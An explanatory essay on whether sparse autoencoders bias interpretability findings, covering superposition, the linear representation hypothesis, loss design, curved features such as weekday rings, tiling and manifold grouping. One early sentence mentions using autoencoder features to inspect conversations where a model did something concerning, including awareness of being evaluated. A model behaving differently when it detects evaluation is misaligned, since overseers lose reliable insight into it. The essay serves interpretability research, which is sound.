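# Whether sparse autoencoders bias what is found in neural network activations

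## What a sparse autoencoder does to activations and why its neutrality is questioned

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal computations of a larger one. It takes a list of numbers that the larger network produces partway through its computation and rewrites the list as a weighted sum of a few patterns from a large set it has learned. Researchers then interpret the patterns as concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or text in Arabic script. The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks arrive at their outputs. It became prominent in that field in 2023 and 2024 and remains in use. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), notes from the company that makes the Claude models, describes SAEs as "a valuable tool" for studying safety-relevant behaviour. Anthropic's researchers pick out conversations in which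 a model did something concerning and check which patterns were active, including those for distress and for awareness of being evaluated.

The patterns an SAE finds might be present in the network, or they might be the only kind the method can return. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) take the second possibility seriously in *Projecting Assumptions*, writing that an SAE "determines what can be seen at all". According to Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, simpler methods beat SAEs when a researcher already knows which concept to detect or steer, and such results led Google DeepMind's interpretability team to give SAE research a lower priority. The same paper defends SAEs as tools for finding concepts that nobody had specified. The doubt about where the patterns come from matters most for this use, where SAEs look most useful, because researchers have no known answer to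 check the output against.

### Neurons and superposition

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a vision model processes an image as small patches. At each layer, the network holds a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token or patch. Interpreting this vector one entry at a time mostly fails. In many layers each entry is the output of one neuron, and a neuron can respond to several unrelated things. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), the Anthropic work that did much to popularise SAEs, describes a neuron in the vision model Inception v1 that responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. It also reports a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

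The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. A feature is the unit in which a network represents a concept. If each feature had its own neuron, a layer with d neurons could store only d features. In superposition, each feature instead has a direction, meaning a fixed pattern across the activations of all d neurons. Only d directions can be exactly at right angles to one another, but a space with thousands of dimensions has room for far more that are almost at right angles. The features then interfere with one another somewhat, which is tolerable as long as only a few are present at a time. Any single neuron takes part in many of these directions, which would explain why it responds to unrelated things.

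Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition, though. Bricken and colleagues trained networks in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules superposition out, and the neurons still mixed unrelated inputs. They explain why with a toy calculation, in which one neuron either fires or does not, and there are four equally common kinds of input, each followed by its own next token. The average prediction loss is about 0.8 if the neuron fires for one kind of input and about 0.7 if it fires for two, so training favours the mixture. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis.

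### The linear representation hypothesis

Superposition presupposes that features are directions in the first place. That claim is the linear representation hypothesis. Chris Olah, one of the founders of this line of research, restated it in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) as two tenets:

- Composition as addition: when several features are present, the activation is the sum of their vectors. Feedback in an informal writing style would be the vector for feedback plus the vector for informal style.
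- Intensity as scaling: the length of a feature's vector gives its strength, or perhaps the model's confidence that the feature is present. A passage that is probably about Monday, but ambiguous, would carry a shorter Monday vector.

An activation x is roughly z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …, where each dᵢ is a direction and each zᵢ is the strength of the corresponding feature in that activation. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues, 2026) gives the formal version on which SAEs are based. This version also requires far more directions than dimensions, little overlap between any two directions, and only a few nonzero strengths in any one activation.

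Olah stressed that neither tenet requires a feature to be one-dimensional, and faulted the team's own earlier definition for conflating the two ideas. He was responding to *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), which reported that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. Each entry in an SAE's catalogue is a single direction, so anyone who reads an SAE in the usual way, with one entry per concept, assumes more than Olah's version of the hypothesis does.

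The linear representation hypothesis has a weak version, in which some features are directions, and a strong version, in which all of them are. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, credits Lewis Smith with making this distinction in 2024. The weak version has broad support. Barez and colleagues point to linear probes, simple classifiers that read a concept off an activation by measuring how far it extends along one direction, and to steering, in which researchers add a vector to the activations and the model's behaviour changes accordingly. This evidence does not establish the strong version, because finding many features that are directions does not rule out others that are not. The survey also cites counterexamples, and concludes that linearity is a useful approximation in some settings rather than a universal law.

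An SAE builds in the strong version even when its users believe only the weak one. Training pushes it to reconstruct the whole activation using only directions, so anything else in the activation must either be split across catalogue entries or be left out of the reconstruction. If only the weak version is true, a given entry may still be a real feature, but we can't infer the contents of the network from the catalogue as a whole.

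Hewitt also tested the tenets on common language models. In one experiment, Hewitt found a single vector that steered a model towards four different tasks, depending only on the vector's length. If intensity were scaling, lengthening the vector should have strengthened the same effect. In another, Hewitt found two vectors that steered towards different tasks, but whose sum steered towards an unrelated third. One objection is that Hewitt found these vectors by numerical optimisation, which may turn up odd directions the network never produces by itself. Hewitt replies that vectors from SAEs are no more natural, and invites anyone who disagrees to define "natural". That seems fair as a point about definitions, but the experiments show how a network responds to vectors added from outside and leave open how it stores its own concepts. Hewitt also grants that some directions may be truly linear.

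### The encoder, the decoder and the penalty

Suppose that the hypothesis holds. Recovering the features then means finding, for each activation, a few directions that add up to it. Sparse coding, a technique that neuroscientists used in the 1990s to study vision, does this by running a separate search for every input, which is too slow for the activations of a modern language model. An SAE replaces the search with a single layer of trained weights, the encoder:

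z = g(Wx + b)

A second set of weights, the decoder, rebuilds the activation from the result:

x̂ = Dz + b′

Each entry of z is a latent, and a latent is active when its entry is above zero. Row i of the matrix W determines when latent i is active; column i of D is the direction that it contributes. The columns of D together form the dictionary. The vectors b and b′ are constant offsets, and g is a function that sets most entries to zero. Training adjusts W, D, b and b′ to lower a loss, averaged over a large collection of activations:

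loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The squared error measures how far the reconstruction is from the original activation. The sum is the sparsity penalty, and λ sets its weight relative to the reconstruction error. Training uses no labels or list of concepts. Either the columns of D must have a fixed length or the penalty must account for their length. Otherwise training could shrink every zᵢ and lengthen every column by the same factor, which would drive the penalty toward zero without changing the reconstruction.

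In 2023, Bricken and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on 8 billion activations from a one-layer language model with 512 neurons, and focused their analysis on a dictionary of 4,096 latents. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, with dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token, and the reconstruction reproduced at least 65% of the variance in the activations. About 65% of the latents in the largest dictionary were never active over a sample of 10 million tokens.

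Bricken and colleagues chose a one-layer encoder over a proper search partly because it is cruder. The encoder is faster, and they worried that a stronger method might recover features that the language model itself cannot access, whereas the encoder resembles the model's own layers. Their choice therefore rests partly on a guess about which features the network can access.

Later designs keep the decoder and change how latents fall silent:

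- ReLU, the original, sets negative values to zero and leaves the rest to the penalty.
- JumpReLU gives each latent a threshold and sets everything below it to zero; its penalty counts the active latents instead of adding up their strengths.
- TopK keeps the k largest values for each activation and has no penalty term.
- BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch of activations at once, so that complex inputs can use more latents and simple ones fewer, as *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) explains.
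- Matryoshka SAEs nest small dictionaries inside larger ones and train each to reconstruct the activation without the latents outside it. The aim is to curb absorption, in which a specific latent takes over part of a general concept and the general latent falls silent where it should fire.

All five favour few active latents. None of them requires the latents to be statistically independent, although Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) observe in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that people often use SAEs while implicitly assuming that concepts are independent directions. Two latents may often fire together without extra penalty, because each is penalised only for its own strength. The loss also has no term linking one token's code to the next. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) formalise this in Bayesian terms in *Priors in Time*. Minimising the loss means finding the most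 probable codes under a prior belief about them. Because the penalty is a sum over tokens, that prior treats each token's code as independent of all the others.

An SAE's loss scores each activation separately, which amounts to a prior that activations in a sequence are independent. But in the two language models that Lubana and colleagues measured, the preceding 500 tokens accounted for up to 80% of an activation's variance. Mencattini and colleagues show that the loss also ignores how image patches are arranged, since shuffling their activations leaves it unchanged. An SAE can still learn latents that stay active through a whole passage, but the loss doesn't reward it for doing so.

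### One activation, several exact answers

Two dimensions are enough to show how the penalty enters the result. Let a dictionary hold three directions of length 1, namely d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8), and let the activation be x = (2.6, 0.8). With the offsets at zero, each of these codes reconstructs x without any error:

| Strengths of d₁, d₂, d₃ | Reconstruction | Active latents | Sum of strengths |
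|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6, 0.8, 0 | (2.6, 0.8) | 2 | 3.4 |
| 2, 0, 1 | (2.6, 0.8) | 2 | 3.0 |
| 2.3, 0.4, 0.5 | (2.6, 0.8) | 3 | 3.2 |

The squared error is zero in every row, so only the penalty distinguishes the codes, and it is lowest for the one that uses d₁ and d₃. The network may have built x from those two directions. It may instead have built x from d₁ and d₂, in which case the favoured code includes a concept, d₃, that played no part. The activation is the same pair of numbers in both cases, so the choice of code comes from the penalty and not from the data.

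A different design can favor a different code. If the penalty counts active latents, the first two codes tie with two each, and the outcome depends on the weights the encoder learned from other activations. TopK with k = 1 excludes all three codes. Its best reconstruction uses d₁ alone with strength 2.6, which leaves a squared error of 0.64 and represents the activation with one concept, while the exact codes use two or three.

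Defenders of the method can reasonably reply that an SAE learns its dictionary from billions of activations rather than one. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) prove that a large collection of activations can tightly constrain the dictionary. Suppose that a network builds every activation from at most K directions out of a total of M, and that the directions are spread out enough for sparse codes to be recoverable. Suppose also that every combination of K features occurs with sufficiently varied strengths. Then no other dictionary of size M reproduces all the activations with K directions at a time. No dictionary of any size can reproduce them all with fewer than K, and a dictionary smaller than M needs at least 2K for some activations.

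The three directions in the example violate the condition on spread, because three directions in a plane are always linearly dependent. The condition is much easier to meet in a space with thousands of dimensions, so the example shows that the ambiguity is possible, not that it is common. The theorem assumes the linear representation hypothesis, so it cannot be evidence for it. Peng and colleagues acknowledge this and concede that a reader might take such a strong conclusion as a reason to doubt the hypothesis. One ambiguity remains in any case when two features always occur together in the data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states that, in general, no unsupervised method that learns from reconstruction can reliably separate such features without additional assumptions.

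### Three claims inside one worry

To a person with a hammer, the saying goes, everything looks like a nail. Applied to SAEs, the saying is too loose to test as it stands. It bundles together three claims that call for different evidence:

1. The output always has the form of directions, whatever the network contains.
2. The method misses concepts of another form, or breaks them into pieces.
3. The usual scores look good either way.

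For any input, even random noise, the decoder equation makes x̂ a weighted sum of columns of D plus a constant, so the output always consists of directions. This is harmless in itself, but it becomes a problem when someone cites the form of the output as a discovery. For instance, Barez and colleagues support the weak linear hypothesis partly by noting that SAEs recover linear, steerable features at scale. Successful steering is evidence because it could have failed, but the dictionary's linearity is not, because the decoder guarantees it. The assumption of linearity can also carry over into later measurements. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) uses SAEs to estimate how many features a network packs into a layer, which requires assuming that latents correspond one-to-one with genuine features and that features combine mainly by addition.

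Whether SAEs miss or fragment other kinds of concept is an empirical question that depends on both what networks contain and how a given SAE design handles it. Hindupur and colleagues argue that every encoder suits concepts arranged in a particular way, so changing the design can expose some concepts and hide others. Bhalla and colleagues, however, argue that an SAE that reconstructs activations well must preserve their geometry, curved or not. The information is therefore still there, but they argue that it may be scattered over latents that make little sense individually.

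The claim about scores determines how much the other claims matter, because researchers could discard bad dictionaries if scores reliably identified them. The usual scores are explained variance (the share of the activations' variance that the reconstruction reproduces), L0 (the average number of active latents) and the automated interpretability score, which measures how well a language model's written description of a latent predicts where the latent fires. In the example above, the codes in the first two rows of the table have perfect explained variance and the same L0 of 2, though at most one of them can match how the network built x. In the founding papers, Bricken and colleagues spent considerable time looking for a simple measure of success and found nothing satisfactory, and Templeton and colleagues, who also had no gold standard, relied on the training loss as a proxy. The training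 loss measures how well a dictionary met the method's own target, but not whether that target was right.

### What a trustworthy instrument would do

People who doubt an instrument can check it without settling the theory behind it. Four checks suit an SAE.

A neutral sparse autoencoder (SAE) should recover features that are already known. Experimenters can test this by building synthetic activations from features they choose, the ground truth, and comparing the SAE's latents with those features. If they build the activations as sparse sums of nearly orthogonal directions, the data fit the SAE's own assumptions. Failure on such data would be strong evidence against the SAE, but success would be little evidence that it works on a network that breaks those assumptions.

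A neutral sparse autoencoder should also find the network's own features again when it is retrained from different random weights. The same should hold when the researcher chooses a different dictionary size or different training data. Here too, failing the test is stronger evidence of bias than passing it is of neutrality, because a biased autoencoder can make the same errors every time.

An SAE should not find much when there is little to find. A network with random weights has learned nothing about language, so an SAE trained on its activations should score clearly worse than one trained on the real model's activations. This check tests the claim about scores more directly than the other three do.

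Last, the directions should be ones that the network uses. An activation can contain information that doesn't affect the output, and the training objective still rewards reconstructing it. Bricken and colleagues point out that training doesn't use a direction's effects later in the network, so those effects can serve as an independent check. Researchers can strengthen or remove one latent's contribution and see whether the output changes as expected from its label. They can also replace x with x̂ and measure how much worse the model performs.

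## How the decoder handles concepts that are curved or have several dimensions

The day of the week is the best-known concept that doesn't fit on a single direction. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Joshua Engels and colleagues found this using SAEs for GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They grouped latents with similar decoder directions, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and plotted the rebuilt points along the axes on which they varied most. In both models, the points from one group formed a ring of the seven days in calendar order. Other groups formed rings of months and, in GPT-2, of the years of the twentieth century.

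These rings are evidence against reading an SAE as a list with one concept per latent. They were found using SAEs, so the decoder's restriction to directions doesn't hide such shapes altogether. But researchers usually label latents by inspecting them one at a time, and the shapes aren't visible that way.

Any handful of related latents may form some shape, so Engels and colleagues called a two-dimensional feature irreducible only if no rotation of the axes splits it into two statistically independent parts (as latitude and longitude might split) or into parts that never occur together (as breeds of dog might). Real data rarely meet this definition exactly, so they scored 1,000 groups of GPT-2 latents by how close they came. The rings for days, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th. To test whether models use the rings, they took prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and overwrote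 Monday's position on the ring with another day's. In the early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, this shifted the answer almost as far as replacing the layer's whole activation did.

It is much less clear how common such features are. Engels and colleagues found few others that they could interpret. They couldn't tell whether such features are rare, have more than two dimensions, or were missed by their grouping method.

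### Seven spokes or one ring

A ring can still be linear under the two tenets in Olah's reply in the Anthropic notes. Each point on the ring defines a ray from zero, and moving round the ring changes which day the ray represents. On this view, the ring is a continuous family of one-dimensional features, none more basic than the rest. Engels and colleagues agree, and say their title means only that the features need more than one dimension.

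The reply implies that distance from zero should track intensity or confidence, which can be tested. It also raises the question of why the days of the week should count as one ring instead of seven separate features that happen to lie in a plane. Olah suggested looking for continuity. If a model places midnight on Tuesday between Tuesday and Wednesday, that favours a ring.

Evidence supports the part about intensity. In the groups that Engels and colleagues found, the axis of greatest variation was usually intensity, so the ring is better described as the cross-section of a cone. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) varied how strongly a prompt indicated one day over another, from "always on Monday, never on Tuesday" to an even split. As the split became more even, the activation moved inward along one day's ray. At the even split, it was 21–27% closer to the centre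 and had hardly turned towards the other day.

Later tests have given less support to the claim that the ring of weekdays is continuous. Engels and colleagues had found that "very early" and "very late" shifted a day's representation towards the previous and next day respectively, as expected if the ring is continuous. Gupta and colleagues reproduced the shift in Llama-3.1-8B using clock times, but it was at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart on the ring. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused similar shifts. The researchers also gave the model sentences that called for an hour, such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", and pushed the activation halfway to the next day along the ring. This changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. A push of the same size in the direction off the ring that separates late from early changed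 it by one to two hours, so the model does represent the time of day, but not along the ring.

Gupta and colleagues also moved the activation round the ring in equal steps at an early layer. The model's output barely changed near each day and changed fast in between. The results on ordinary web text were similar. The surrounding words shifted the activations for all seven days together, and once the researchers had subtracted this common shift, the activations fell into seven clusters with little between them.

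If only seven places on the ring are occupied, a dictionary with one latent per day would describe them well. The days of the week, the standard example of a curved concept, would then be a poor example of one that an SAE breaks up. Seven separate labels would still leave out the calendar order, which shows only in how the directions lie relative to one another. However, part of the staircase comes from the output probabilities of the day names, and Gupta and colleagues caution that nobody yet knows whether low sensitivity reliably marks the places that a network uses. Days are also discrete to begin with, and Gupta and colleagues left continuously varying concepts such as colour for later work.

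Counting is closer to the continuous case. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model has to track how many characters the current line already holds. The average activations for counts from 1 to 150 lie on a twisting curve, and six dimensions hold 95% of their variation. When the researchers replaced the activation's position in these six dimensions with that of another count, the model broke the line in a different place. A linear probe predicted the count with an R² of 0.985, where 1 is perfect, so a straight-line fit would have looked convincing even though the averages lie on a curve.

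In a crosscoder (a relative of the SAE) with 10 million latents, ten latents covered this curve. One was active when the line held roughly 35 to 55 characters, another from 45 to 65, and the ranges were wider at higher counts. In this pattern, called tiling, many latents cover one manifold, each active on its own stretch. The ten latents closely reconstructed all 150 average activations, with slight kinks near the latents' own directions. Gurnee and colleagues found similar latents in dictionaries of other sizes, so the positions of the stretches are not purely accidental. But someone who saw only the latent for 35 to 55 characters would have no reason to suspect that it was part of a counter. Gurnee and colleagues call the extra work of reassembling so many pieces a "complexity tax".

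### The cheapest way to cover a circle

The training loss leads to tiling, as the example of a circle shows. Let the activations be the points of a circle of radius 1, and let the dictionary hold n evenly spaced directions of length 1. Latents can't be negative, so a point between two neighbouring directions needs some of each, and those two are enough to rebuild it exactly. The sparsity penalty adds up the strengths of the latents. This sum is 1 when the point lies on one of the directions and reaches its maximum, 1/cos(180°/n), halfway between two neighbours.

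| Directions | Largest sum of strengths | Average sum | Largest squared error with one active latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.41 | 1.27 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 1.08 | 1.05 | 0.15 |
| 24 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 0.02 |

When two latents may be active, four directions reconstruct every point without error, so the other twenty only lower the penalty. The sum can never fall below 1, since directions of length 1 can't reach a point at distance 1 with less. Going from 4 to 8 directions cuts the largest sum by 0.33, and going from 8 to 24 cuts it by only another 0.07. The last column shows a separate incentive to add directions in designs that cap the number of active latents. If only one may be active, four directions lose up to half of a point's squared length, and 24 lose at most 2%.

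Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained real SAEs on such a circle, with 4, 8 and 24 latents among other sizes. The latents spread out around it, each active on a shorter arc as their number grew, and the total loss kept falling slightly until there were dozens of them. (With more than four latents, a one-layer encoder can only approximate the ideal strengths.)

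A sparse autoencoder that fits a circle with 24 directions explains nearly all of the variance, as it would if the data were 24 separate concepts that happened to point in those directions. Good reconstruction with few active latents is therefore not evidence that the data consist of straight directions, because enough latents can approximate any shape with short straight pieces.

*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) proves that the same incentive exists beyond the circle example when the penalty is on summed strengths. With two latents along perpendicular directions that span the plane, the penalty makes the loss lowest when each strength is slightly too small, by some amount s. The reconstruction then misses the point by s along both directions and by 1.41s along the diagonal between them. Adding a latent lowers the loss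 whenever the miss along its direction exceeds s, so a diagonal latent lowers it even though the first two could already reach every point. The same holds for any extra direction inside the feature's space, in two or more dimensions.

The proof assumes that each activation gets its best possible code, that the feature's values spread evenly over a sphere, and that the penalty isn't too strong. It doesn't cover TopK, which has no such penalty. Dalili and Mahdavi prove a different bound for cases where the number of active latents is limited. If a feature fills d dimensions and at most k latents may be active for it, with k smaller than d, the number of latents needed grows at least in proportion to (1/ε)^((d−k)/k), where ε is the tolerated error. For a feature with three dimensions and one active latent, the bound quadruples each time the tolerated error halves. Once k reaches d, reducing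 the tolerated error no longer requires more latents.

Their experiment on artificial data is consistent with this. They trained TopK SAEs and counted the latents that carried 90% of a feature's reconstruction. With 64 latents active per input, a feature with 16 dimensions used about 32 latents. With 32 active, it used about 647, and the reconstruction was worse. A feature with four dimensions used about 8 in both cases. So a TopK SAE can represent a multidimensional feature compactly, with about two latents per dimension, if k, the number of latents active per input, is large enough. Nobody knows how large k needs to be for a real model.

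Dalili and Mahdavi also propose an alternative in which each unit is a small subspace instead of a direction. In Mistral 7B, they count 77 SAE latents that respond to month names, compared with 8 of their groups. This comparison somewhat overstates the groups' advantage, because each group holds eight directions, which makes 64 in all. The advantage is clearer in how concentrated the activity is. The 12 most active latents supply 28% of the SAE's activity on month names, whereas two groups supply 67% of the group activity, and one of the two contains the whole ring of months in order. On GPT-2, the alternative's reconstruction was slightly worse than that of the standard designs.

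### Capture, shattering and dilution

Bhalla and colleagues give the fullest account of what an SAE can do with a manifold. They replace the sum of directions in the linear representation hypothesis with a sum of points on manifolds. Each activation is

x = m₁ + m₂ + …

where each term is a point on a different manifold and only a few manifolds take part at once. If every manifold is a ray, this reduces to the ordinary hypothesis. They call the model an additive mixture of manifolds, and they present it as something precise enough to analyse, without claiming that networks satisfy it.

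Two kinds of dimension matter here. A circle has one intrinsic dimension, because a single angle fixes a point on it, but it needs a plane to lie in, so its embedding dimension is two. Their torus, the surface of a doughnut, has two intrinsic and four embedding dimensions. An SAE that describes a manifold economically should need about as many latents as the embedding dimension. From this Bhalla and colleagues derive three outcomes:

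- In capture, a small fixed group of latents, no larger than the embedding dimension, rebuilds every point of the manifold. The latents act as coordinate axes.
- In shattering, each latent covers its own patch, and the patches hardly overlap.
- In dilution, several latents are active at each point, neighbouring points share some of them, and no small group accounts for the whole.

Shattering and dilution are both forms of tiling, and either can go with a low reconstruction error.

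A theorem gives conditions under which a dictionary can capture a manifold that lies in a k-dimensional space. Suppose the dictionary contains k latents whose directions span exactly that space, and no two directions in the dictionary have a cosine similarity above 1/(2k−1), where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. If the reconstruction error is small, an ideal search over the dictionary rebuilds the manifold from those k latents with an error of the same order.

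These conditions are hard to meet. For a circle, the limit on similarity is 1/3, but neighbouring directions among the 24 in the table above have a similarity of 0.97, so the theorem does not cover a dictionary that has already tiled the circle. The theorem also assumes that training has produced the right k latents, which is doubtful because the penalty favours extra ones. And it replaces the trained encoder with a step-by-step search that can use negative strengths. The theorem shows that the decoder's directions can capture a curved concept, but experiments are needed to show whether training finds such directions.

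Bhalla and colleagues first ran that experiment on artificial data. They took eight kinds of shape, including circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips and helices, made six variants of each, and placed these 48 manifolds in a 128-dimensional space. Each of the 2 million training points was the sum of four points, each from a different manifold, plus very slight noise. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents, of which between 3 and 25 were active at a time. To score how well an SAE captured a manifold, they kept only the few latents whose directions best explained it and measured how much of the manifold those latents could reconstruct.

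Capture was best with about four active latents. With fewer, latents were shared among several manifolds, and with more, redundant latents became active and each became less specific. The peak is a little puzzling because four of these shapes together need about ten dimensions on average, so four active latents can't fully capture all of them. The score may peak well short of full capture. The benchmark does show that changing only k, the number of active latents, which the researcher picks, changes the outcome on the same data.

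The second experiment used activations from a layer of Llama-3.1-8B, where they have 4,096 dimensions. Bhalla and colleagues trained SAEs of five designs (ReLU, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka) with 32,768 or 65,536 latents, and kept those that explained more than 85% of the variance. They tested concepts such as colour, temperature, age, the day and the year. For each concept, they added latents one at a time, starting with the most useful, and measured how much of the concept's variation the selected latents could reconstruct. Averaged over concepts and designs, the fit levelled off only when the number of latents was well above the embedding dimension. They conclude that current SAEs dilute manifolds.

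The latents for years show this. Some are active for a particular decade, while others follow the last digit and become active once every ten years. The labels for both kinds tell a reader something true, but the path from 1900 to 1999 appears only when the latents are combined. Temperature is a plainer case. In *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a summary by Goodfire, the company where much of the work took place, one latent is labeled "Cold weather and its effects" and another covers extreme heat, which is the opposite end of the same scale.

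Temperature also shows that a concept needn't be curved for this to happen. Bhalla and colleagues list its shape as a line, as they do for age, formality and sentence length. An SAE latent can only produce points along one ray from zero. The points on a line that doesn't pass through zero lie on different rays, so the line needs two directions.

That list also weakens their claim that manifolds are everywhere in language models. They chose each concept because its values are ordered or continuous, and for most concepts they wrote a template in which little else changed. Sentences that differ only in temperature are likely to form a simple low-dimensional shape in any reasonable representation. Their steering results are stronger evidence, because moving the activation between the averages for successive values changed the model's answers smoothly. But when Gupta and colleagues steered weekdays,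 they saw smooth changes near the output and abrupt ones at an early layer, and Bhalla and colleagues steered at a layer between the two. Whether steering at an early layer also produces smooth changes for colour and temperature is still untested.

Bhalla and colleagues argue that good reconstruction preserves the geometry, so the problem is that the geometry becomes harder to interpret. This criticism is narrower than the claim that SAEs find the structure they were designed to find whether or not it is there, and the evidence supports it better. However, SAEs preserve only the geometry they reconstruct. With a cut-off at 85% of the variance, up to 15% may contain shapes that no grouping of the latents can recover.

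If they are right, two common complaints about SAEs have the same cause. One is that retraining an SAE produces different latents. A circle can be divided into arcs in many equally good ways, so two runs can have no latents in common and still describe the same circle. Consistent with this, Bhalla and colleagues found that single directions matched poorly across different SAEs, but the coordinates those SAEs assigned to points on a particular manifold matched closely.

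The other complaint is that steering with single latents works poorly. On a ring of seven evenly spaced days, adding Tuesday's direction to a Monday activation produces a point in a direction halfway between the two days and 1.8 times as far from the centre as either. Reaching Tuesday also requires subtracting Monday's direction. This is a plausible explanation of steering failures for concepts that lie on manifolds, but Bhalla and colleagues don't show that manifolds account for most of the recorded failures, and concepts with a single direction can have steering problems too.

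### Finding the groups again

If the unit of meaning is a group of latents, someone has to find the groups. Engels and colleagues grouped latents by the similarity of their decoder directions, which worked for the days of the week. Bhalla and colleagues argue that this method will often fail, because latents for the same manifold can have dissimilar directions. Under capture, the latents act as coordinate axes and may be at right angles to each other. Under tiling, latents on opposite sides of a ring point in opposite directions.

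They look instead at which latents are active together. Simple counts mislead here, because a latent that is nearly always active will seem related to everything, and two concepts may occur together merely because of what people write about. Their remedy is the Ising model, which physicists devised for magnets. Each latent becomes a switch sᵢ, equal to +1 when it is active and −1 when it isn't, and the probability of a whole pattern of switches is proportional to

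exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ)

The term hᵢ accounts for how often latent i is active overall. The coupling Jᵢⱼ, with each pair counted once, measures how strongly latents i and j depend on each other, given all the other latents. Couplings within a group should be positive under capture, because the latents are active together, and negative under shattering, because one latent's activity excludes the next. Dilution gives a mixture of signs. A standard algorithm for finding communities in networks then groups the latents by the absolute size of their couplings, and a further test checks whether the codes in each group occupy only a few dimensions.

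On the artificial data, the method recovered the shapes of all the manifold types. On Llama-3.1-8B, with a single BatchTopK SAE, it found groups for temperature, colour and political leaning without labels. It also found a group nobody had looked for, which tracks how uncertain or imprecise a scientific measurement is.

The evidence that Ising couplings beat other measures of similarity is thin. The comparison on real data covered only three concepts with three latents each, chosen in advance with the help of labels, and a simple conditional count of joint activity separated them about as cleanly. A more basic problem is that the method works worst on dilution, which is what Bhalla and colleagues observe in practice. Capture and shattering leave a clear pattern in the couplings, but dilution leaves a muddled one, and a latent that takes part in several manifolds muddles it further. Bhalla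 and colleagues call the procedure a workaround. Goodfire doubts that processing latents after training is the most efficient route, but it has a commercial interest in that view because it says it is developing its own architectures for the purpose.

### Latents as a budget

Besides scattering concepts across latents, tiling could leave fewer latents for rarer concepts, because a dictionary has a fixed number and a common manifold may take up many of them. Michaud and colleagues model training as allocating these latents among features. If feature i occurs in a share pᵢ of the data and receives nᵢ latents, the total loss is the sum of pᵢL(nᵢ) over all features, where L(n) is the loss that remains on a feature after it receives n latents. The formula assumes that each latent is used for one feature and that different features occupy perpendicular spaces, which they acknowledge are idealisations.

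When every feature is a single direction, one latent is enough to capture each feature, so N latents capture the N most common features. For a manifold, L(n) may keep falling slowly, as it did for the circle, so adding another latent to a common manifold can reduce the loss more than giving a rare feature its first latent.

The number of features found depends on two exponents, α and β. Suppose the frequency of the i-th most common feature falls off as i^−(1+α), and the loss on a feature falls as n^−β when n latents represent it. A large α means that features quickly become rare, and a small β means that adding latents to a manifold keeps bringing small gains. If α is below β, the number of features found grows in proportion to the total number of latents, N. If β is below α, it grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)), so the number of features found per latent shrinks towards zero. With α at 0.5 and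 β at 0.1, using ten times as many latents would yield about 5.4 times as many features.

A single manifold can take up most of a dictionary's latents. In one simulation, Michaud and colleagues made only the most common feature a manifold and gave every other feature a single direction. With α at 0.5 and β far below it, a dictionary of 100 million latents found 3 million features, and nearly all the remaining latents represented the manifold. A researcher could easily mistake the large number of latents, and a loss that kept improving with dictionary size, for progress.

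These figures come from a formula, but when Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on artificial shapes, they found a reason to be less worried. The SAEs did tile hollow spheres, and on those of higher dimension the loss kept falling up to at least 10,000 latents. Every point on a hollow sphere is equally far from the centre. When they let that distance vary between 0.5 and 2, the SAEs stopped tiling and the loss levelled off at about two latents per dimension, one for each end of each axis.

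Evidence from real activations suggests that distance from the centre varies. The weekday ring is a slice of a cone, and uncertain days lie closer to its centre. Michaud and colleagues regard this variation as probably the strongest argument that manifolds do no such harm in practice.

They also looked for heavy tiling in SAEs trained by others. If thousands of latents covered one small manifold, many would have a decoder direction nearly identical to another latent's. Few did in SAEs for the language model Gemma 2 2B. In some of these SAEs, between 10 and 100 latents had a neighbour with a similarity above 0.97, and in the one SAE they examined closely, the neighbour was never active in over 250 million tokens. Nearly identical directions were more common in SAEs for the vision model Inception v1, but some may be duplicate latents, which the penalty does little to prevent.

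Michaud and colleagues leave open which regime real SAEs are in, and estimates of the exponents have not settled the question. For hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions, β was about 0.05, which is low enough to cause problems for most values of α. To estimate α, Michaud and colleagues sorted the latents of two Gemma SAEs by how often they were active and measured slopes of −0.57 and −0.74. They interpreted these as an α of roughly 0.5 to 0.7. But by their own formula the slope is −(1+α), which would make α negative, and the model does not allow that.

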